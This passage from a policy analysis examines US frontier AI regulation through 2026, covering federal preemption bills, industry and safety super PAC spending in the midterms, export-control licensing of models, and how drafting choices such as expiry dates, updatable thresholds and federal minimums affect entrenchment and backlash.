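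Few people were happy with the bargain. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort overall but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime". Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the proposal was the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but opposed passing it as written. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it was unclear which state laws the courts would strike down. Bullock would have accepted a bill that preempted only the states' frontier safety laws and replaced them with stronger federal versions.

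Bullock also noticed that parts of the draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. This is some of the best evidence so far that an early state law can make a later federal one easier to write. It is weaker evidence that the state laws made Congress want to act, because Trahan said she came to support the bill because of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In July the same group of legislators introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would have preempted state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but left states free to protect consumers and children. It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's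 *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that by mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber.

By early December there were three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The table shows how the federal proposals changed.

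| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Main federal measures |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocks nearly all AI-specific laws for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Preempts laws on developing models for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Preempts rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Safety frameworks, outside assessments, emergency power to suspend a model |
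| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Leaves stronger laws in place | Outside evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Leaves stronger laws in place | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Leaves stronger laws in place | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

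*Sources: Bullock; Roll Call; BillTrack50; Hashim and colleagues.*

After two years of state bills and a well-funded campaign against them, members of Congress were proposing stricter rules and asking the states to give up less authority. This trend is the opposite of what the backlash view would have predicted.

But these bills will probably be hard to pass. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Obernolte, who co-led the first FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Preemption could easily return as a condition for those votes.

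### Two super PAC networks

Less than two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, several of the industry's richest investors and executives launched the super PAC Leading the Future. It began with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and it supports a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

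The founders had a model in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake collected a huge sum and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly candidates in both parties. When Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit almost immediately. A super PAC with that reputation can influence legislators without spending on their races, because they know it could spend against them.

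A rival network, Public First, launched some months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Gage reports that Anthropic itself gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit, although Sledge notes that the company barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other funds on politics.

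These donors complicate the claim that safety rules protect the leading companies. Gage lists among Leading the Future's beliefs that regulation entrenches incumbents, yet one of the group's largest donors is Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the industry's clearest incumbents. If Brockman expected safety rules to protect OpenAI from competition, he would be paying to remove that protection. He may instead think that the rules would cost OpenAI more than they would cost its rivals, or that a single federal rulebook would be cheaper to follow. OpenAI itself has also differed from the super PAC, for example by supporting the Illinois law.

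### The New York primary and the November elections

The largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. He later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

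Leading the Future could now tell other legislators that the sponsor of a safety law had lost. But the side supporting Bores had spent nearly twice as much, so money alone does not explain his defeat. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing an opponent of regulation over Bores.

The two networks then became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

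By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive races in November, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and lost all three. The Democrats Public First supported won, including Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now represent San Francisco in Congress. Most of the Republicans it supported lost. Two other groups, which Gage calls "AI Populists" because they attack the industry's political power, together targeted ten candidates, all of whom lost.

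Party affiliation explains these results better than AI policy does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Republicans did badly whichever network supported them. Gage warns that one can hardly separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. Still, the results make it harder for Leading the Future to frighten legislators as Fairshake did. Fairshake had a poor year too. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

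Published totals for AI super PAC spending differ because they come from different trackers. Gage's figure of $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. It counts the independent expenditures that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the Federal Election Commission by November 6. An independent expenditure is money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Stan's figure of $79 million, covering 68 House and Senate seats, comes from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch.

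The gap probably exists because the trackers include different groups and payments. Late filings cannot explain it, because the larger figure is the earlier one. In the South Carolina race, for instance, Gage found $3.2 million in official records and $4.8 million in press reports. That race could account for almost a quarter of the gap. Similarly, Stan's figures for the Bores primary add up to about $23 million, while Sledge gives $21.3 million.

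Both totals are far below some sums in earlier headlines. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) cited a report that put the sector's election spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A network's funds are also a poor measure of its spending on candidates. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million unspent. It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a campaign-finance watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

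Either way, the supporters of regulation spent more. Gage counts $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups. Patashnik's work on backlash focuses on how a policy's losers organise against it, but here their organising also helped produce a larger campaign for regulation.

### What voters objected to

There is little sign that the voter backlash of 2026 was against safety rules. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim and colleagues report a poll, published by Transformer in December, in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Voters who think AI is moving too fast have no obvious reason to punish legislators for regulating it.

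The clearest results came from local votes on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Gage counts 41 ballot measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and the industry lost all but one. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats in key races.

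"AI backlash" can mean opposition to AI rules or opposition to AI and the companies building it. Some supporters of early regulation worry about the first kind, which came mainly from investors, executives and trade associations that wanted fewer rules. The frontier laws angered a small number of very rich people, unlike the seat-belt interlock, which had angered millions of drivers. The second kind of backlash came from the public and mostly pushed politicians towards more control.

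The data-centre votes are also not evidence of support for frontier safety laws. A resident can oppose a data centre because it is noisy and may raise local electricity bills without having any opinion on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so its results do not separate opinions on the two. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres, automated jobs and products "that no one asked for", as well as fears that AI might "kill us all".

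Nobody has yet measured how much each concern moved votes. Messages about jobs and children did best in the earlier test of campaign messages, and the ballot measures suggest that data centres are a similar concern for voters. If so, legislators could satisfy many angry voters by restricting data centres without regulating frontier developers. Leicht warned of something like this in 2025.

### De facto licensing

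While Congress debated, the Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models without a new law. In early June 2026 the president signed an order creating a "voluntary framework" for reviewing them. The order says it does not create mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have done so without a statute.

On June 12 the Commerce Department instead used an existing power to require Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them, including the company's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)). An official later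 told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). The government later relaxed the controls, and by July 1 Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026)).

In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of users vetted by the government. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

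Companies may refuse a review, but the word "voluntary" means little now that they know the government can make them withdraw a model overnight. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, therefore calls the arrangement licensing in practice. It adds that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics that is generally friendly to the technology industry, had made the same main point in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described the June order as involuntary preapproval.

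Anthropic's experience counts against the view that government control naturally favours incumbents. Anthropic, one of the market leaders, was the first company to lose a product under the new regime, and the second company to accept limits was also a market leader. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture, but any such strategy had not captured the Commerce Department.

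But Anthropic went without its best models for only two weeks, which is a weak test of whether such a system favours large developers. The company could afford the interruption, and the order left its older models on sale. A start-up with only one frontier model might have lost its customers and its next round of investment. A government that decides case by case also has reason to trust companies it already knows, as the FDA seems to do with drug makers. A permanent case-by-case system could therefore still favour large developers over small ones, even if it sometimes hurts the large ones badly.

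The regime could also favour companies on good terms with the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of Claude. That motive is unproven, but secret criteria make such favouritism easier, and a company that spends its time pleasing officials gains an advantage unrelated to its size or the safety of its models. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger. The state laws avoid most of it because they give no official the power to approve a release.

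In September the administration added a voluntary accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. One headline called the commitments "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have until December 31 to hire external auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The administration had strongly opposed state laws like the one in Illinois, but it was now asking for a version of the audit in that law. The accord could help Congress by showing that audits are practical, or it could persuade legislators that they no longer need to require them. It also gives six large companies an early say in what an AI audit should involve.

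### How far state safety rules caused the opposition

State safety rules clearly influenced what the industry spent its political money on. Leading the Future, a super PAC, wants Congress to override state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, and it spent the equivalent of more than a quarter of the industry side's recorded total on his primary alone. SB 1047 had already brought many of the opponents together. Without these bills, the super PAC would have had a weaker case to make to donors and no RAISE Act sponsor to target.

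Several other causes would have been present anyway. The crypto industry had just shown, or seemed to have shown, that a single-issue super PAC could unseat a senator, and AI companies and their investors had become rich enough to copy the tactic. Andreessen had opposed AI regulation before any state proposed a frontier safety law. When President Trump took office in January 2025, supporters of federal preemption gained an ally in the White House, which made spending on Congress more worthwhile.

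Frontier safety bills were also only a small part of what the industry wanted to stop. Colorado had passed its broad AI law in 2024, and legislators elsewhere were proposing rules on many other uses of AI. Leading the Future's three competitive races in November were in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, none of which had a frontier safety law. The group was trying to influence who would write national rules as well as punish the states that had acted first.

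Some AI super PAC would probably have appeared by 2026 even without SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, but perhaps later, with less money and different targets. The failure of the moratorium may have mattered as much as any state law, because it showed the industry that it lacked the votes in Congress. Private messages among the founders from the summer of 2025 could settle this, but none are public.

The opposition has achieved rather little for its money so far. It may have helped persuade Governor Hochul to weaken the RAISE Act, and it can claim some credit for Bores's defeat, but it has not repealed any of the three state frontier laws or won federal preemption. The same money might have achieved more in a year without Mythos or the fights over data centres. Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles and is looking ahead to 2028.

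## Is the problem early timing or the way a rule is written?

Critics of early AI laws often blame timing for problems caused by bad drafting. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the same text would cause the same trouble if it passed several years later. If so, the wording is at fault. If almost any wording would cause trouble now, because nobody understands the technology well enough or the law lacks a stable majority, legislators are acting too soon.

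The problems with Colorado's 2024 law came mostly from how it was written. Attorney General Phil Weiser objected that it would burden many organisations that only used AI, and the same law passed in 2030 would have burdened them too. The problems with SB 1047's computing threshold came from both timing and drafting. Few people in mid-2024 expected small models to improve so much by using more computing power on each question, but a threshold based on a company's spending would not have depended on that forecast.

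California offers the best comparison. After the controversy over SB 1047, state legislators drafted bills that relied more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A year after vetoing SB 1047, the governor signed SB 53, and most large developers accepted it. SB 53 was early in much the same way as SB 1047, since no catastrophe had occurred and the technology was still changing quickly. The different outcomes suggest that SB 1047's content hurt it more than its timing, although the governor's expert report also helped SB 53. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

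In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that early timing is itself a problem. They say statutes are "sticky" because businesses reorganise around them and compliance staff come to depend on them, so a law that legislators wrote before they understood a problem can do damage for decades. Their example is California's flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants. They would leave most AI harms to the courts, which can apply the law of negligence and defective products as cases arise. That may work for a faulty product, but a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a disaster that kills thousands, and the developer might be unable to pay the damages.

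### A simple model of acting early

Suppose legislators can pass a mild rule now and may pass a strong one later. Let *h1* be the risk of a catastrophe before the strong rule could take effect, and *h2* the risk afterwards. The early rule removes a share *w* of *h1*. It also changes the chance that the strong rule passes by *d*, which can be positive or negative. If the strong rule passes, it removes a share *s* of *h2*. Ignoring other costs, acting early reduces total risk if:

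w × h1 + d × s × h2 > 0

This example uses assumed values to show how the formula works: *w* is 0.1, *h1* is 2%, *s* is 0.5 and *h2* is 10%. The early rule then removes 0.2 percentage points of risk. The strong rule would remove 5 points if it passed, so reducing its chance of passing by 4 percentage points adds back 0.2 points of risk and cancels the gain. If *h1* is 5% instead, the early rule removes 0.5 points, and the strong rule's chance of passing would have to fall by 10 percentage points to cancel that.

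With these inputs, a mild rule can do more harm than good even if it makes a strong rule only slightly less likely. But if it made the strong rule 4 percentage points more likely, the benefit of acting early would double.

The table represents the four views as different inputs, with *h1* fixed at 2%, *s* at 0.5 and *h2* at 10%. The values of *w* and *d* are also assumptions.

| View | *w* | *d* | Effect of acting early on total risk |
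|---|---|---|---|
| Early rules protect the largest companies | 0.02 | −2 points | Rises by 0.06 points |
| Early rules provoke opposition to later ones | 0.10 | −10 points | Rises by 0.30 points |
| Early rules make later ones easier to pass | 0.10 | +10 points | Falls by 0.70 points |
| A weak first law displaces a stronger one | 0.05 | −5 points | Rises by 0.15 points |

The formula leaves out most of the common worries about entrenchment, such as higher prices and fewer competitors. Entrenchment affects the result only if the leading companies get a rule that does little for safety, which lowers *w*, or later defend the rule's flaws, which lowers *d*. Even a *w* of 0.1 may be too high for California's law, which mostly made existing practice mandatory.

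Some people who want to wait disagree mainly about *h1*. While SB 1047 was pending, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the models then available were not dangerous. If *h1* is close to zero, an early rule has almost no direct benefit, and even a tiny fall in *d* outweighs that benefit. Someone who expects dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly should use a larger *h1*. Leicht conceded that his argument was less persuasive in that case.

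Ball also expected governments to act fast once they felt threatened, as they did in the pandemic. That would limit how much an early rule could raise the chance of passing a strong rule later. If the strong rule already has a 95% chance of passing, *d* cannot be more than 5 points.

The formula also assumes that the early rule does not affect the quality of the later one. Suppose the strong rule has a 60% chance of passing either way, but reports required by the early law help legislators write it better, and *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.55. That removes another 0.3 points of risk, which is more than the early rule removes directly. If legislators copy the early law's weak wording and *s* falls to 0.45, the expected reduction in risk shrinks by 0.3 points.

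Legislators can influence *w*, *d* and *s* through how they write the first law. The table gives the likely effects of seven design choices. These effects are judgements, because nobody has tested the choices on frontier AI laws.

| Design choice | Effect on entrenchment | Effect on backlash |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Lower: a flawed rule ends unless legislators renew it | Lower at first, higher as the date approaches |
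| Compulsory review | Slightly lower, if legislators act on it | Small |
| Threshold that officials can raise | Lower: small developers stay exempt as computing gets cheaper | Lower |
| Phased duties | Lower: newcomers start with light duties | Lower at first, but opponents have time to organise |
| General standards | Mixed: newcomers can use their own methods but face more uncertainty | Depends on the penalties |
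| Public testing capacity | Lower, unless newcomers wait longer for tests | Small |
| Federal minimum | Possibly higher: each extra state rule adds a fixed cost | Higher among companies, lower among states |

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Dickinson and Frazier recommend expiry dates because these dates force a rule's supporters to show that it works. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would have ended its preemption of state laws after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The summary mentions no expiry date for the federal duties on developers, but *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

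The bargaining in 2029 would have been affected by whether the duties expired with the preemption. If only the preemption expired, companies would have to ask Congress to renew it, and supporters of regulation could demand stricter duties in return. If both expired, each side would lose something and have a reason to negotiate. Even with the three-year limit, Bullock feared that the draft could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely, because passing AI laws is so much harder for Congress than for the states.

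Expiry dates in other American laws have had very different results. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many new semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Opponents only had to block its renewal in 2004, and the ban lapsed. Congress set expiry dates for many of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then made most of those powers permanent in 2006. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had wide support but lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 because of a budget deadlock.

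In all three cases, renewal seems to have depended more on politics than on a careful review of the evidence. A frontier safety rule could be especially vulnerable because, even if it prevents a rare disaster, its supporters may have nothing visible to show for it after three years. Its opponents would also know years in advance when to spend money fighting renewal.

Congress can avoid some of this danger by putting the expiry date on an emergency power instead of on the whole law. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act did this with the commerce secretary's power to suspend a dangerous model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding of danger. A developer could therefore recover from a mistaken order without Congress repealing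 anything. This protection would fail if officials renewed orders routinely, although the developer could challenge the orders in court.

A compulsory review is gentler than an expiry date because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline for the first report. The state's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of safety incidents on the same schedule, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It is therefore too early to know whether legislators will use either document.

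California's lawmakers may hesitate to change their definitions alone, whatever the quality of the advice, because their law would then no longer match those of New York and Illinois, which use the same thresholds. OpenAI supported the Illinois law partly because it matched the others.

### Thresholds that officials can update

In California only the legislature can change the thresholds, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The July FRONTIER Act would have let a new under secretary of commerce raise but not lower the federal thresholds for computing, revenue and spending.

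An under secretary who could raise the thresholds but not lower them could exempt ordinary models as computing got cheaper, and small companies would not have to worry about being brought under the act by a lower threshold. But if another small model like o1-mini proved dangerous, only Congress could bring it under the act. Developers just above a threshold would also have a reason to lobby the under secretary to raise it, while nobody could ask the under secretary to lower it. Letting the under secretary move thresholds both ways would solve that problem, but it would leave small developers less certain of their exemption.

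Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a company-based threshold, which would need fewer updates. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and that legislators without technical training can keep track of these companies. They reject thresholds based on dangerous abilities, partly because a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for those abilities.

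The FRONTIER Act would have classed a company as "large" if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, had over $50 million in revenue, and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. Compared with the states' $500 million revenue test, this would have covered more companies that give their models away. A company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model could still have fallen below the spending threshold.

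The main argument for updating thresholds is that fixed ones have a poor record. There is much less experience with updated thresholds, and it is unclear whether officials could keep up with the technology.

### Phasing in duties

Legislators can phase in duties by company size, so that a new company takes on more of them as it grows. Under the July FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have had to publish a report with each new model. Large developers would also have had to write a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed it. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a licensed outside organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions were good enough.

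Legislators can also phase in duties by date, as Illinois did by delaying its audits until 2028. Dickinson and Frazier suggest a "sunrise clause", under which a duty starts only once a condition is met, such as the regulator having enough experts to assess what companies submit. Otherwise, they warn, paperwork piles up without anyone learning from it, and they cite the environmental impact statements that American agencies must write before major projects. An average statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million, and government auditors found little information on whether the benefits justify the cost.

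A sunrise clause based on staffing is easier to apply than one based on what AI can do, because a regulator's experts are easy to count. But it also makes the law easy to block, because the duty never starts if opponents persuade the legislature not to fund the regulator. A fixed date avoids this, but the people who have to prepare may miss it, as Europe's standards bodies did with the high-risk rules.

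Europe also offers some evidence for starting with simple duties that produce information. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule but postponed its heavier rules for high-risk systems. This evidence is weak, because the heavier rules were more likely to be delayed anyway.

### General standards or detailed procedures

A regulator can require developers to make their models "safe and secure", or it can specify exactly which tests to run. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Detailed rules are easier to enforce and let companies know what to expect, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. General principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and writing more detailed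 rules as officials learn.

Their advice depends on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Google surely can, but vague duties may be much harder for a start-up whose investors want to know the cost of compliance. So general standards do not always favour newcomers, even though newcomers avoid having to copy an established company's procedures.

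California has adopted general standards with little close supervision. Bullock illustrates the weakness of this approach with xAI, Elon Musk's company, which complied by publishing a framework that covers its precautions only in cursory terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that competitors provide.

Bullock expects a similar problem with the audits in Illinois. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define those standards for AI. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so the auditors may compete to cause them the least trouble. In the formula, weaknesses like these lower *w* because the law stays in force but removes less risk than its supporters hoped.

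Detailed procedures can also lower *w*, as Anthropic found when minor items on its own safety checklist took up most of the effort. The July FRONTIER Act took a middle course. Officials would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each company would have designed its own framework to meet them.

That act's test for adequate precautions was much vaguer. A developer would have had to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweighed it. A company that believed its model would cure several major diseases could argue that the cures justified a considerable risk to everyone else.

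Backlash against a general standard probably depends more on its penalties than on its wording. SB 1047 combined a vague ban on unreasonable risk with potentially enormous penalties, and its critics attacked both. SB 53 is also vague, but a developer that writes its own framework knows fairly well how to avoid a fine.

### Public testing capacity

A compulsory test achieves little without competent people to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a testing proposal that relied on the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It warns that the requirement would have force only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It also questions the plan to create a private testing industry from scratch, because the government might assess the roughly five frontier companies faster and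 more independently.

The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Private auditors would still have done most of the checking. The draft made them immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, so their main reason to be careful would have been the risk of losing their federal licence.

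Bullock, like Leicht, argues for starting early because officials need expertise, and they cannot learn to run a complex regulatory programme in a few months. This answers part of Dickinson and Frazier's argument for patience, because a legislature can fund testing before it knows what a strong rule should require. That expertise could make the later rule better as well as easier to pass.

As Leicht argued, companies have little reason to fight a public body that only tests and advises. The centre's survival after the change of president in 2025 is modest evidence that such bodies can last. But Congress can authorise money and then never provide it. Even a well-funded centre can achieve little under unsympathetic leaders, and Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

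### Federal minimums that let states go further

In November 2026, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. A federal minimum can therefore appeal both to conservatives who care about states' powers and to people who want stricter AI rules.

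The preemption clause in the July FRONTIER Act would have prevented California from requiring audits or fuller reports in response to a new danger in 2028, even if Congress was deadlocked. A federal minimum would let California add those requirements, so a weak federal law would be less likely to displace a stronger state one.

A federal minimum that states can exceed is harder to sell to companies, because many of them want a federal law mainly to avoid 50 different sets of rules. Dickinson and Frazier also warn that one large state can end up regulating the whole country, as California did with furniture. The risk of a patchwork may be smaller than companies fear, since New York matched its law to California's without a federal requirement. But New York weakened its law to do so, which suggests that states allowed to go beyond a federal minimum will not necessarily do it.

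One compromise is a single set of federal duties that states can also enforce. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) said that state attorneys general could have enforced the Great American AI Act's safety standards, and the July FRONTIER Act had a similar provision. Companies would have followed one set of rules, and states could have acted if federal officials lost interest. But state attorneys general could have enforced only the duties Congress had written, even if those turned out to be weak.
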